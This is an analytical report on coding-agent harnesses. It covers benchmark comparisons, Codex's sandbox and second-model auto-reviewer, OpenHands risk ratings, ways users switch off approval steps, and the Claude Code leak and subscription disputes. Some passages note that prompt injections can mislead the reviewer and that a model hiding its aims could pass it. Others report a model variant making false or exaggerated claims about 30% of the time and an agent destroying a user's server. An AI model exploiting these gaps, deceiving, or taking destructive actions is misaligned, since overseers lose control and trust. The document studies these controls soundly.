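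The Princeton team was unsure of the cause. It suggested that Anthropic might have tuned the Claude 4.5 models to work well with Claude Code, or that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions, which had helped weaker models, might have hindered a stronger one. If the tuning is responsible, someone who leaves Claude Code can't easily make up the loss, but if the instructions are responsible, deleting some of them might be enough. A run with a bare shell loop would help to separate the two explanations, but the team compared Claude Code only with its own harnesses.

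In *Just a wrapper?*, Gundlach, Brown and colleagues used the wider HAL data, which cover 18 models on benchmarks that include programming, web browsing and scientific work, to argue that harnesses matter a great deal. For most benchmarks, they compared a harness built for that benchmark with HAL's generalist harness, in which the model takes every action by writing Python code. In the most extreme cases, the specialised harness reached the same accuracy for about a hundredth of the cost. They also found that, after allowing for cost and benchmark, harness choice explained more of the variation in scores than model choice did.

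This is weaker evidence about vendors than it might seem. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison depends heavily on the generalist harness used as its baseline, and they warn that the specialised harnesses may be fitted too closely to their own benchmarks. Adjusting for cost may also hide part of the difference between models, because stronger models tend to cost more. And most of the better harnesses in the data did not come from a model's vendor. A large harness effect can therefore benefit someone who leaves a vendor's harness, since they can choose one that suits the job.

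*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) found another large effect when it compared ReAct with two harnesses that make the model plan before it acts. GAIA tests general-assistant work such as finding information online and reading files. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored up to 28 points more with a planning harness, while GPT-5.5's scores differed by only 6 points.

The 28-point gap excludes runs affected by a software fault, and it falls to 14 points if those runs count as failures. The harnesses also had different tools. ReAct had a web browser that the model had to operate itself, while the other two had a search tool and a text editor. On questions that depend on finding facts, a search tool could matter more than a plan. But neither planning nor search requires a vendor's product, and Starace built the planning harnesses with an open-source toolkit.

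### Why the results disagree

The type of task explains part of the disagreement. Coding agents work mostly through files and commands, and a shell already provides both. A model that has to search the web needs a tool for it, and a harness with a poor search tool will do badly however good its loop is. CORE-Bench fits this explanation less well, because installing software and running code are also shell work. Its large gap probably comes more from CORE-Agent than from the tasks.

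Poor setup can greatly lower a model's score. Liu and Han describe a study by Zheng and colleagues in which the same model and harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one, so the difference came from the code that joined the harness to the test. Starace cites an older example, in which Claude Sonnet 3.5 scored 33% on SWE-bench Verified in a basic setup and 62.2% in one that its testers had worked harder on. These results suggest that a short harness loses little performance if it works properly, but that a badly connected one can lose most of what a good model can do.

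Some models fit particular harnesses better. In Liu and Han's tests, Qwen3.8-27B did 8 to 9 points worse in OpenCode than in the other two harnesses. The likely reason is that Claude Code prompted the model to continue when a reply reached the maximum length, but OpenCode did not, and 34 of its trials ended that way. Yet DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash did 14 points better in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent on the 45 hard tasks, though the gap was less than 2 points on the larger set.

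Training can fit a model more closely to one harness. Liu and Han cite work by Thangarajah and colleagues, who found that models trained on records from one harness lost as much as 29 points in another. Gundlach and colleagues suspect that Anthropic could get a similar advantage by training Claude inside Claude Code, though they say they can't show from their data that it has. The results for Opus 5.5 suggest that any such advantage is small for fixing bugs, but they don't rule out a larger one in work that resembles CORE-Bench. A vendor could also make its next model more dependent on its own harness.

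Many published differences are also too small to detect reliably with the number of tasks tested. Liu and Han cite a study in which scores from ten reruns of an unchanged setup on SWE-bench Verified can vary by up to 6 points. They calculate that a test with 45 tasks would detect a true difference of 13 points only about half the time, while a test with 445 tasks would detect a difference of about 5 points 80% of the time. Vats and Golev used 50 tasks and imec used 64, so neither test could have ruled out a moderate advantage for one harness. Their agreement with larger studies is stronger evidence than either result alone.

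Someone who moves a current model from Claude Code to mini-SWE-agent can expect to lose between zero and a few points on coding. A vendor therefore can't rely on performance to keep capable programmers in its harness, where they would face its approval steps.

### The cost in tokens

Harnesses can differ more in how many tokens they use than in how many tasks they solve. Vats and Golev report the largest gap, about fortyfold with each of two models. Counting tokens used on failures, Goose used about 28,000 tokens per solved task with Qwen 3.6 Plus, while OpenCode used 1.15 million. With MiniMax M2.5, the figures were 37,000 and 1.55 million.

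The true gap may be smaller than fortyfold. Goose's total averages fewer than 800 tokens per turn, which seems too few for an agent that sends its instructions and the whole conversation to the model each time. Goose may have counted text only once, while OpenCode counted it every time it was sent. Vats and Golev list differences in token accounting among the probable causes of the gap, but they consider the ratio robust.

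Liu and Han avoided some of this problem by splitting tokens into new input, repeated input and output, and pricing each at the model vendor's rates. On the hard tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 cost 42 cents per trial in Claude Code and 39 cents in mini-SWE-agent. With GLM-5.3-Flash, Claude Code cost about twice as much as mini-SWE-agent and three to four times as much as OpenCode, and did not solve detectably more tasks.

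One reason is the material that a harness sends with every request. Claude Code's system prompt and tool descriptions take up 16,600 tokens, OpenCode's 7,000 and mini-SWE-agent's 800. But with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-SWE-agent used the most tokens in total, because the model took 141 steps per task there, compared with 104 in Claude Code.

People who run open-weight models pay for time on graphics processors instead. imec estimated that renting the hardware for GLM-5.3-Flash to attempt all 64 tasks cost $22.80 in Codex and $45 in either Claude Code or Pi. The model solved almost the same number of tasks in each harness, so the cheapest choice here was Codex, a vendor's own product running another company's model.

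Newer versions of a harness don't necessarily use tokens more efficiently. Liu and Han cite a study that tested 35 consecutive releases of one harness with the same model. Token use nearly doubled across the releases, with no significant gain in score. Leaving a vendor's harness may raise or lower a user's bill, and the only reliable way to find out is to measure it with the model they intend to use.

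### Cyber tasks with a simple harness

Most of these comparisons concern ordinary programming, but the highest-stakes safeguards concern hacking. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, tests hacking ability with a set of narrow cyber tasks, the longest of which would take a human expert 12 hours. With a simple harness and a limit of 2.5 million tokens, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded almost every time on the longest tasks. AISI did not run the same tasks in a vendor's harness, so the size of any difference is unknown, but a better harness could only have slightly improved success rates that were already near 100%.

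Longer attempts can matter more than the harness. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, the institute and the security company Irregular gave models much larger token budgets than usual. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when it raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens. At the higher limit, an average run cost around $10 and the most expensive less than $60. AISI could not say exactly how much of the success came from the harness rather than the model, though newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones in the same type of harness.

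AISI added a tool that shortens the history during a run so that the models could use such a budget. For very long tasks, the owner of a minimal agent would have to add a similar tool or switch to an open-source harness that already includes one, such as OpenCode.

AISI has since moved to harder tests. Its hardest cyber range (a simulated network for practising attacks) so far is Zero Energy, which has stronger defences than the earlier ranges and no planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt. The comparison is between models, and AISI tested them with their cyber safeguards disabled. A customer who connects their own harness to the public versions would still have to get past those safeguards.

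## Codex CLI and OpenHands: approval steps in open-source harnesses

mini-SWE-agent runs whatever command the model writes. Codex CLI and OpenHands, two much larger open-source harnesses, can check a command first and stop to ask the user. Codex relies mainly on limits that the operating system enforces. OpenHands relies more on the model's own estimate of how risky an action is, and offers a container as an option.

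### Codex's sandbox and approval policy

Codex has a sandbox and a separate approval policy, which sets when Codex must stop and ask. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes the defaults. In a project under version control, which lets people undo changes, Codex can edit files and run commands without asking. It can't write outside the project except to temporary folders, and its commands have no network access. For a folder without version control, Codex recommends read-only access, presumably because mistakes there are harder to reverse.

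Some items inside the project stay read-only too, including the version-control records and the project's Codex settings. If the model could edit those settings, it might loosen its own limits for the next session. By default, though, Codex can read files almost anywhere on the machine, according to Wiesen's *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*. A command without network access can't upload a private letter it opens, but the letter's text still goes to OpenAI's servers if the command's output includes it.

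Users can set approval requests and the sandbox independently. If they turn off approval requests but keep the sandbox, Codex does what it can within the sandbox's limits and never asks for more access. More cautious users can have Codex ask before running anything except a set of read-only commands.

### One command through both controls

Suppose a user asks Codex to fix a failing test. The model writes a tool call to run the project's tests, and Codex runs them inside the sandbox without asking for approval. Any programs the tests start inherit the same limits, as OpenAI's *Sandbox* explains. The tests fail because the project needs a library that isn't on the machine.

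The model next tries to install the library, but the operating system blocks the connection the installer needs to download it. To continue, the model has to request permission to run the installer outside the sandbox. Codex checks the command against any rules the user or employer has written to allow, forbid or require approval for particular commands. If no rule allows or forbids it, Codex shows the command to the user and waits. OpenAI (2026), describing its own use of Codex, notes that the user can approve a single action or that type of action for the whole session.

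If the user agrees, the installer runs without the sandbox's limits; otherwise, the model has to find another way or stop. Most commands never reach this stage, so the user sees few prompts. But an approved command may get more access than it needs. The installer needs to reach only one website, but outside the sandbox it can also change any file that the user can change.

### Limits that the operating system enforces

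Codex builds its sandbox from tools each operating system provides. On macOS it uses Seatbelt, a built-in framework for restricting programs. On Linux it uses bubblewrap, which limits the files and networks a program can see, and seccomp, which limits the requests a program can make to the core of the operating system. Barbaste and colleagues consider this the most serious sandboxing effort among the harnesses they studied.

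When Wiesen joined the Codex team in September 2025, Windows had no suitable way to restrict a coding agent. Users had to either approve nearly every command, including those that only read files, or give Codex full access. Wiesen's first prototype could restrict where commands wrote files, but its network protection was weak. It changed settings that programs conventionally use, so that common developer tools would send their traffic to a dead address. A program could still ignore those settings and open its own connection. Wiesen calls this protection "advisory" and expected some non-malicious programs to bypass it by accident.

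The current version runs commands under a separate Windows user account that Codex creates during setup, and Windows Firewall blocks outgoing traffic from that account. The block no longer depends on programs complying with it. However, setup now needs an administrator's permission, which the prototype did not require.

Users who need network access can turn it on and restrict it to chosen sites. OpenAI warns that this restriction reduces but does not eliminate the risk of an attack in which a site's name passes the check and then resolves to a machine on the user's private network.

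### Automatic review by a second model

Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that frequent approval prompts lead Codex users to weaken their own protection. Some users switch to full access, and others approve commands they don't fully understand. Within OpenAI, a sizable minority of users had a rule that allowed every command beginning with "python", which let Codex run any Python program. One person's configuration always allowed Codex to start another copy of itself with no approvals and no sandbox.

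OpenAI released an alternative, automatic review, in April 2026. When Codex asks to leave the sandbox, a second model answers instead of the user. The sandbox stays the same, and OpenAI's *Auto-review* calls the feature "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant." The second model receives a shortened record of the conversation and the exact action Codex wants to take, but not the first model's hidden reasoning. It checks whether the action would send private data to untrusted places, search for passwords, weaken security in a broad or lasting way, or irreversibly destroy something, and it considers whether the user asked for the action.

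If the reviewer refuses, Codex passes the reviewer's reasons to the first model, with an instruction not to work around the refusal to get the same result. Codex interrupts the work after three refusals in a row, or ten among the last 50 reviews. If the reviewer takes too long or gives an unreadable answer, the action does not run.

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from use inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and ran without review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. After four of the refusals the model found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user. Manual approval would have interrupted people 720 times instead of three.

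Dangerous requests are rare in ordinary work, so the team tested the reviewer on artificial ones. The reviewer refused 90.3% of actions in which an agent had overreached, for example by moving data without permission or doing something irreversible, and 99.3% of actions in which hidden instructions had led an agent to run an attacker's code, leak secrets or upload data. The second figure falls to 90.2% when destructive deletions and tampering are included, though Trębacz and colleagues thought most of the missed cases were not serious enough to block.

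Even on OpenAI's own tests, about one overreaching action in ten gets through. Human and automated testers also misled the reviewer into approving commands. Trębacz and colleagues give no catch rate for people, so their results can't show how the reviewer compares with a tired person clicking through prompts, which is the comparison that matters most to users. They found that the reviewer approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that staff had approved themselves, which suggests that it rarely obstructs normal work.

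The reviewer can't catch harm inside the sandbox, because Codex doesn't consult it there. Trębacz and colleagues also warn against relying on the reviewer to stop a model that deliberately hides its aims, which could write a harmless-looking request.

### OpenHands: a risk rating and a confirmation policy

In 2025 the developers of OpenHands rebuilt it around a software development kit, a set of components that other programmers can use to build their own agents. *The OpenHands Software Agent SDK* (Wang, Rosenberg et al., 2025) describes a two-part approval step. A security analyser rates each tool call as low, medium, high or unknown risk. A confirmation policy then determines from the rating whether the agent must wait for the user's approval. The kit's ready-made policy requires approval when the rating reaches a threshold, which is set to "high" unless the developer changes it.

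In the ready-made analyser, the model that proposes an action also rates its risk, using a field the harness adds to the tool call. When tidying a folder, for example, the model might rate listing the files as low risk and deleting them all as high risk. The agent would then pause before the deletion until the user approves or rejects it. After a rejection, the agent can try something safer. The policy can also change during a session, for instance so that read-only searches no longer need approval.

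Developers can replace either part without rewriting the tools. By July 2026, according to Barbaste and colleagues, OpenHands had added analysers that follow fixed rules. One recognises dangerous patterns in a command, such as downloading a program and running it immediately, writing directly to a disk, or deleting files on a catastrophic scale. OpenHands can combine several analysers and act on the most severe rating. If one breaks down, OpenHands treats the action as high risk.

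A container can limit the damage from an action that the policy lets through. The original OpenHands ran every tool in a Docker container. Wang and colleagues found that the agent and its container could crash separately and leave a session in a broken state, and that people who wanted the agent to work directly on their own files needed special exceptions. The new version runs on the user's machine by default, and the container is optional.

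Over 15 days in which both versions served users, the redesign cut failures caused by OpenHands's own software from 78 to 30 per 1,000 conversations, because the agent and its tools no longer had to communicate over a network. Developers can still isolate the whole agent in one container by changing a few lines of code. But the default has no such barrier, so an action that the model wrongly rates as low risk runs with all the permissions of the user who started the agent.

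### A model's rating and an enforced limit

A rating can take account of an action's consequences. The command that deletes a folder of temporary files may be almost the same as the one that deletes the only copy of someone's photographs. If Codex's sandbox allows writing to both folders, it allows both deletions. A model with the conversation in its context may identify the photographs as important and request approval before deleting them.

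A model's misunderstanding can affect both the action it proposes and the risk rating it gives that action. If it mistakes a user's photographs for temporary files, it will propose deleting them and rate the deletion as low risk. A prompt injection can also influence both. OpenHands marks text from a project's files as untrusted to make this harder. Codex uses a separate model with a narrower job to review actions, but that model reads much of the same conversation, so the same injection may influence it too.

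An enforced limit works regardless of the model's judgement. If commands have no network access, an upload fails whether the model misjudged it as harmless, followed an attacker's instructions or made a typing error. Wiesen's first network block didn't rely on any model's judgement either, but it wasn't really enforced, because any program could ignore it. When Codex uses outside tools, such as a connection to a company database, it always asks for approval before an action labelled as destructive, but this safeguard depends on the tool's developer to label actions correctly.

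Enforced limits are also crude. A sandbox without network access stops an agent from downloading a useful library as well as from sending out a stolen password, so people have to make exceptions, and every exception needs someone's judgement. A harness can let the sandbox handle routine commands and save judgement for the exceptions, which is roughly how Codex works.

The developers of Pi, the open-source harness without a sandbox, worry that a partial sandbox inside the program "would be easy to misunderstand as a security boundary," as quoted by Barbaste and colleagues. Codex's sandbox is much stronger than the kind they had in mind, but users can misunderstand its boundary too. The operating system restricts only the commands that Codex starts, so a user can still open another window and run the same command there.

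### How much skill it takes to do without approvals

Anyone who can install one of these programs can quickly turn off its approval steps. OpenAI documents a Codex CLI mode with no approvals or sandbox, though it labels the mode dangerous and advises against it. OpenHands includes a policy that never requires approval. Google's Gemini CLI can approve every action automatically, a mode that Barbaste and colleagues describe as intended only for scripts and automated testing.

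Vendors have good reasons to let users turn off approval prompts and sandboxing. Nobody is there to answer the prompts when a job runs overnight. Someone who has already put Codex in a suitable container may not need a second sandbox inside it, and the inner sandbox sometimes can't run there. OpenAI warns that a malicious project could still steal whatever is in the container, including the user's Codex login, so it recommends running Codex this way only on projects the user trusts.

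An agent that never asks for approval can still have limits. Codex can run without approval prompts and with read-only access, which suits automated checks on a project. When OpenCode runs without a user present, it refuses every action that would have needed approval. Hermes, an open-source harness from Nous Research, blocks a dozen types of catastrophic command, such as wiping a disk, even in the mode that approves everything else. Barbaste and colleagues explain that Hermes locks this setting at startup so that hidden instructions can't switch the mode on later.

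Codex CLI has the Apache 2.0 licence, as Brethof AI's *Codex CLI review* notes, and the OpenHands kit has the MIT licence. Both let anyone use, modify and redistribute the code, including commercially, mainly on condition that they keep the copyright and licence notices. Neither requires them to keep an approval step. A modified Codex that uses OpenAI's models must still pass the checks on OpenAI's servers.

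Changing the source code takes more skill than choosing a documented mode, because the programmer has to find the relevant part of a large program, understand what depends on it and build a new version. OpenHands makes this easier by keeping the approval step separate from the tools, and a coding agent can help with either program. But someone who only wants an agent that never asks for approval has little reason to do this. A documented mode takes minutes, a minimal agent takes less than a day, and a fork probably takes longer than either.

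### The upkeep of a fork

People usually fork a harness for other reasons, such as supporting their own company's models or changing the interface. They then have to decide what to do each time the original changes. In *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens by counting releases and commits (recorded code changes) for five open-source harnesses between March 2025 and February 2026. For comparison, they included Microsoft's code editor VS Code and GitHub's command-line tool.

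| Program | Releases per week | Commits per day |
|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | 18.0 | 34.2 |
| Codex | 12.4 | 13.0 |
| Gemini CLI | 10.3 | 21.0 |
| Qwen Code | 10.0 | 19.9 |
| OpenHands CLI | 1.5 | 2.8 |
| VS Code | 0.8 | 47.9 |
| GitHub CLI | 0.6 | 4.8 |

Codex had 518 releases in 293 days, but release counts overstate the work of maintaining a fork because they seem to include test builds. Qwen Code had 288 releases, of which Ben Sghaier and colleagues list fewer than 50 as stable. Commits are a better measure, and VS Code has more of them than any of the harnesses over the same time. Someone maintaining a fork of Codex would still have about 90 changes a week to merge, compared with about 20 for OpenHands CLI.

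Most of these changes cause no trouble, because version-control software can merge them automatically unless they alter the same lines as the fork. Approval code is a poor place for private changes, though, because vendors keep redesigning it. Barbaste and colleagues described two safety mechanisms in Codex in April 2026. In July they described four, adding the second-model reviewer and a way for users' own programs to intervene before an action. They also found that OpenHands had dropped an older security analyser and added new ones. Someone who had changed the earlier code would have had to work out how to make the same change in a different design.

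The owner of a fork can avoid this work by ignoring new releases, and may lose little performance by doing so. In the study by Ben Sghaier and colleagues that found rising token use across 35 releases of Qwen Code, one of the earliest releases had the highest score, 39%. But the study used the same model throughout, and a fork that never changes may struggle with newer models. Wang and colleagues had this problem when a provider added requirements for messages sent to models that reason at length. The resulting bug caused most of the remaining failures in the redesigned OpenHands. An old fork also misses security fixes, including fixes to its sandbox.

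Maintaining a full commercial fork can take a lot of work. Qwen Code, which the Chinese company Alibaba forked from Gemini CLI to support Alibaba's own models, had nearly 4,000 commits in 201 days. A personal fork with a few small changes needs far less work. Forks can also outlast the original. Google ended Gemini CLI's service for ordinary consumers in June 2026 and replaced it with a closed-source program, but anyone can still build on the published code.

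### Why these controls protect the user

OpenAI presents Codex's controls as a way to protect the user's code and data and to reduce misuse. They suit the first purpose much better, because by default the user answers the approval requests. A user who intends to attack someone else's network can therefore approve the requests themselves.

Automatic review is a partial exception, because the second model can refuse something the user wants. But the reviewer treats an explicit request from the user as a reason to approve a risky action. The user can also have the reviewer reconsider a refused action, write a different policy for it, or go back to answering approval requests personally. This design makes sense for keeping an agent within its instructions, but little sense for restraining the person who gives them.

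*Inside the Codex sandbox* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex runs commands "with limits you control." The Japanese version calls training and alignment the foundation of OpenAI's approach to agent safety, with the harness's protections as an additional layer.

These controls can prevent accidents that may be expensive. In a bug report titled *Told to reboot a server, it destroyed systemd, destroyed containers* (lasertiger), a Codex user claims that the agent damaged their own server and caused more than $10,000 in losses. This is one person's account, but it describes the sort of harm that an approval step can help prevent.

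### Where the controls bind someone: employees

An employer can set the same controls as defaults, which employees can change during a session, or as requirements, which they can't, according to OpenAI's *Managed configuration*. Requirements can make the sandbox or automatic review compulsory, forbid the mode that never asks for approval, and block particular commands, websites, files and outside tools. If an employee chooses a forbidden setting, Codex switches to a permitted one and notifies them. If the employer and employee have conflicting rules about a command, the stricter rule applies.

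OpenAI applies these requirements to its own staff. Codex must stay in the sandbox, can contact expected sites freely, and needs approval for unfamiliar ones. Employees must log in through the company's ChatGPT workspace, which also records what Codex does. When security software flags something unusual on a laptop, another AI agent examines Codex's logs to find out what the employee asked for and which actions Codex approved, then passes its analysis to the security team. For agents that run continuously, OpenAI combines the sandbox and automatic review with monitoring and a separate identity for each agent.

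The requirements have gaps. Codex can download them from OpenAI when an employee logs in, but if the download fails and the machine has no valid saved copy, Codex starts without them. Employers can avoid this by installing the requirements on the machine itself. On Windows, a ban on reading certain files covers Codex's own file tools but not the shell commands it runs. To keep a file from the agent there, an employer should also use the operating system's file permissions.

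These requirements apply only to Codex. An employee could avoid them by installing a fork, or by writing a minimal agent and connecting it to a personal API account, if the machine allowed it. The employer therefore also has to control which programs can run on the machine and which servers the machine can contact. Companies already do this with device-management software and network firewalls, so an employee who writes a different harness may be unable to run it or connect it to a model.

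## Claude Code: a leaked harness and limits on other clients

Anthropic keeps the source code of Claude Code closed, while OpenAI makes the code of Codex CLI public. Anthropic's *Legal and compliance* requires companies that offer Claude Code inside their own products to leave the program unmodified. If secrecy and rules could keep people using Claude Code, its approval steps would be hard to avoid. Two events in 2026 tested whether they could. In January, Anthropic stopped subscribers from using their plans in other developers' harnesses, and on 31 March the source code of Claude Code leaked.

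### What leaked and what didn't

Vendors of closed programs often scramble the code they distribute so that people can hardly read it. For debugging, they keep a source map, a file that links the scrambled code to the original. *Inside Claude Code* reports that Anthropic left a source map in version 2.1.88 of Claude Code. The map pointed to an archive of nearly 2,000 files on Anthropic's own cloud storage, according to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code*. Jenkins (2026), in *The Claude Code leak that spurred 8,100 DMCA takedown notices*, puts the leak at 512,000 lines of code. Security researcher Chaofan Shou noticed the map and posted about it. Anthropic blamed human error in packaging the release and told Axios that no sensitive customer data or credentials had leaked. It was the second leak of Claude Code's source in just over a year.

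The archive contained the harness and some information about models. Readers found more than 40 tools with their own permission checks, a system for running several agents at once, and a three-stage method for shortening long conversations. They also found unreleased features, including an agent that would keep working in the background. According to *Inside Claude Code*, one version of a model code-named Capybara made false or exaggerated claims about 30% of the time, up from 16.7% for an earlier version.

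But the archive contained only code that already runs on the customer's computer, not the model weights. Someone with all 512,000 lines still needed an account to get answers from Claude. Their requests still went to Anthropic's servers, where the company's account checks and classifiers ran as before.

Jenkins suggests that Claude Code may be so valuable because of how it prepares instructions and context for the model. If so, the leak gave competitors something important. Liu and Han's comparison with mini-SWE-agent suggests a smaller loss, at least for fixing bugs. More worrying for users, attackers could study the permission checks to find dangerous commands that they miss. Attackers can already do this with Codex, though, and people who want to fix such faults can read the code too.

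A leaked copy also becomes outdated. By July Anthropic had reached version 2.1.206, and Barbaste and colleagues, who worked from the March source, warn that the current program may differ. An old copy lacks later security fixes, but it may still work nearly as well as a newer one, like the year-old release in Liu and Han's tests.

### The takedowns

Anthropic tried to have the copies removed under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a US law that lets copyright owners ask a website to take material down without going to court. GitHub disabled about 8,100 repositories, each containing a project's files and their history.

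Many of these repositories contained no leaked code, because the takedown also removed legitimate forks of Anthropic's public Claude Code repository. One belonged to the developer Theo Browne. PiunikaWeb (2026) reports that he had only edited a skill, a file of instructions for the agent. Anthropic said it had not intended to remove legitimate forks and was working with GitHub to fix the problem. According to Jenkins, it narrowed the request within hours to one repository and 96 forks.

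The takedowns could make the source harder to find, but not secret again. *Inside Claude Code* reports more than 40,000 forks before Anthropic removed the package, and people also had private copies that GitHub couldn't delete. More than three months later, Barbaste and colleagues could still use a circulating copy for their study.

Jenkins also questions how much copyright protection the code has. Claude Code reportedly wrote about 90% of its own source code, and an American appeals court has ruled that work created entirely by an AI can't be copyrighted. It is still unsettled whether a programmer who directs a coding agent contributes enough to count as the author.

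### A rewrite on the same day

Copyright is harder to enforce against a program that does the same job with different code. On the day of the leak, the Korean developer Sigrid Jin used OpenAI's Codex to rewrite the core of Claude Code in Python, producing Claw Code. Slashdot's *Anthropic Issues Copyright Takedown Requests To Remove 8,000+ Copies of Claude Code* (2026) quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the programmer behind the rewrite wanted to keep the information available without risking a takedown.

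Claw Code (2026) dates the Python version to 08:16 Pacific time on 31 March. The history of Claw Code's *Rust port foundation* (2026) shows that a version in Rust, another programming language, followed about two and a half hours later. By 3 April, Claw Code's *Parity Status* (2026) listed 48,599 lines of Rust, 292 recorded changes and three authors.

Jin's team of three could hardly have typed all this by themselves in four days, but coding agents did much of the programming and review. The team presumably divided up the work, told the agents what to build and decided whether the results were good enough. That takes experience, but far fewer hours than writing the code by hand. It also doesn't require help from the company whose product is being copied. Codex belongs to OpenAI, and Jin thanked xAI for credit to use its model Grok.

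Four days is a poor estimate of how long it takes to create a large harness from scratch, because Jin's team could consult the original whenever they needed to know what a component should do. Anthropic's engineers had to work this out by designing features, releasing them and learning from users. The Rust version was also only about a tenth as long as Claude Code, although line counts in different languages are hard to compare.

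Supporters described Claw Code as a "clean-room" rewrite. Traditionally, one team studies a program and describes what it does, and a second team that has never seen the code builds a new program from the description. Claw Code's developers separated these steps much less. Claw Code's *Rust port foundation* describes a component that read the leaked source, and tests to confirm that the component could extract information from it. The project maintains that it contains none of Anthropic's code. Jenkins points out that nobody has tested this in court, and thinks the rewrite might count as a derivative work, which would need Anthropic's permission.

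### What the popularity of Claw Code doesn't show

GitHub users can give a project a star, which works as a bookmark. Claw Code advertises that it passed 50,000 stars two hours after publication, faster than any earlier project, and Barbaste and colleagues report about 100,000 within days. Starring a project takes one click and doesn't require installing it, and many people probably wanted to follow the story, support open-source software or annoy Anthropic.

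The program was far from finished when most of these people found it. Claw Code's description of the Python code lists files that mainly print summaries of the rewrite's progress, and it says the project can't yet fully replace the original. The first Rust version had a placeholder interface and skeleton components. If the two hours began with the Python version on 31 March, the project reached 50,000 stars before it had any Rust code.

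*PARITY Gap Analysis* (2026), a comparison the project prepared on 1 April, shows more clearly what worked. The Rust program could hold a conversation, save it, connect to Anthropic's API and run an agent loop. It had about 19 tools, less than half as many as the original. It lacked many of the original's commands and had no system for plugins, the packages that add features to a harness.

Claude Code lets users set up hooks, which are programs that run before or after a tool call and can block it. The Rust version loaded the user's hook settings and mentioned them in its instructions to the model, but it appeared to have no code to run the hooks. A user who had written a hook to block dangerous commands could therefore see it in the settings and wrongly assume it was working. The program did check permissions before running a tool, but its makers chose their own default for how much the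 agent could do without asking.

The project's later tests don't show how well it performed either. The 3 April status file describes ten scripted scenarios in which the program exchanged messages with a simulated server. These can confirm that it sends requests in the right form, but not how many bugs it would fix in a real project. Someone who only wanted Claude to work without Anthropic's approval steps didn't need the leak or the rewrite, since a minimal agent already made that possible.

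The rewrite adds evidence about the rest of a large harness, such as its terminal interface, saved sessions and history management. These features once took a professional team a long time to build, and they gave people a reason to accept the vendor's version. With the source or a detailed description, a few experienced people directing coding agents can now reproduce many of them in days. Other companies also copy features without a leak. Barbaste and colleagues found that Codex had adopted Claude Code's hook names and could import Claude Code settings and sessions, and that OpenHands could read Claude Code plugins.

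### The January block on subscription logins

Customers can pay for Claude through a subscription or the API. The main individual subscriptions cost between $20 and $200 a month in early 2026 and came with usage limits. API customers pay for each token. Subscribers sign in through OAuth, which gives the program a credential to send with each request, while API customers use a key. OpenCode and other outside harnesses had let people use Claude with their subscription credentials.

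According to *Anthropic's Third-Party Claude Crackdown*, Anthropic's servers started rejecting those credentials from outside harnesses at about 02:20 UTC on 9 January. Anthropic gave no advance notice. In an error message, it told users that the credential worked only with Claude Code. Customers could still connect the same harnesses with an API key, at API prices.

Thariq Shihipar, who works on Claude Code at Anthropic, told users that the company had tightened its protection against other programs posing as Claude Code. According to VentureBeat, his main reason was that outside harnesses caused faults and unusual patterns of use that Anthropic couldn't diagnose. When one of these programs failed, its users often blamed Claude. Anthropic's abuse filters had also automatically banned some accounts. Shihipar acknowledged that these bans were mistakes and promised to reverse them.

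Critics thought the main reason for the change was money. A user on Hacker News pointed out that a month of heavy use could cost more than $1,000 through the API, while the most expensive subscription cost $200. Critics argued that Anthropic could afford this only if most subscribers stayed well below their limits, and that Claude Code slowed people down. An outside harness could keep an agent working all night. The programmer David Heinemeier Hansson called the change "very customer hostile". Another developer thought Anthropic had been gentle, since it could have banned the subscribers or billed them at API prices.

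These explanations are compatible. A vendor that receives error reports from its own program has less information about failures in someone else's. But faults alone don't explain well why the API was left open, because a badly written harness causes trouble however its user pays. Cost explains the policy better, since an API customer who uses more tokens also pays more. OpenAI chose differently, and OpenCode's creator announced that the two companies would work together to let Codex subscribers use their plans in OpenCode.

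### From a ban to monthly credits

In February, Anthropic changed its terms to restrict subscription logins to Claude Code and its chat service, Claude.ai, according to ifeng's *Anthropic刚说免费送Agent额度，结果2小时后就反悔了* (2026). Outside use evidently continued, since an estimated 135,000 copies of OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that people control through messaging apps, were running when Anthropic announced a wider ban.

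In an email that a user reproduced in *Tell HN*, Anthropic told subscribers that from 4 April they could use outside harnesses with a Claude login only if they paid separately for "extra usage". The rule would apply first to OpenClaw and then to every other outside harness.

By this time Anthropic was giving reasons much closer to those of its critics, citing the strain that outside agents put on its computers. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, said these agents made poor use of prompt caching, in which a provider saves its processing of earlier text so that it doesn't have to repeat the work when a harness resends the conversation. Anthropic designs Claude Code to use caching well, and a harness that doesn't can cost much more to serve for the same job.

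TechDefused's *Anthropic cuts off Claude Code subscribers from third-party AI agents* describes a complaint from OpenClaw's creator, who had joined Anthropic's main competitor. He said Anthropic copied popular features into its own harness and then locked out the open-source program. Anthropic had an obvious commercial interest in doing so, but he also had one in accusing it. The technical explanation is at least plausible, because some harnesses can use far more tokens than others for the same task.

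In May Anthropic announced a compromise. From 15 June, subscribers would get a monthly credit for outside harnesses and for automated use of Claude. VentureBeat's *Anthropic reinstates OpenClaw and third-party agent usage on Claude subscriptions* (2026) lists credits of $20 for the cheapest paid plan and $100 or $200 for the larger individual plans. Subscribers would spend the credit at API prices and pay extra for any use beyond it. Unused credit would expire at the end of the month.

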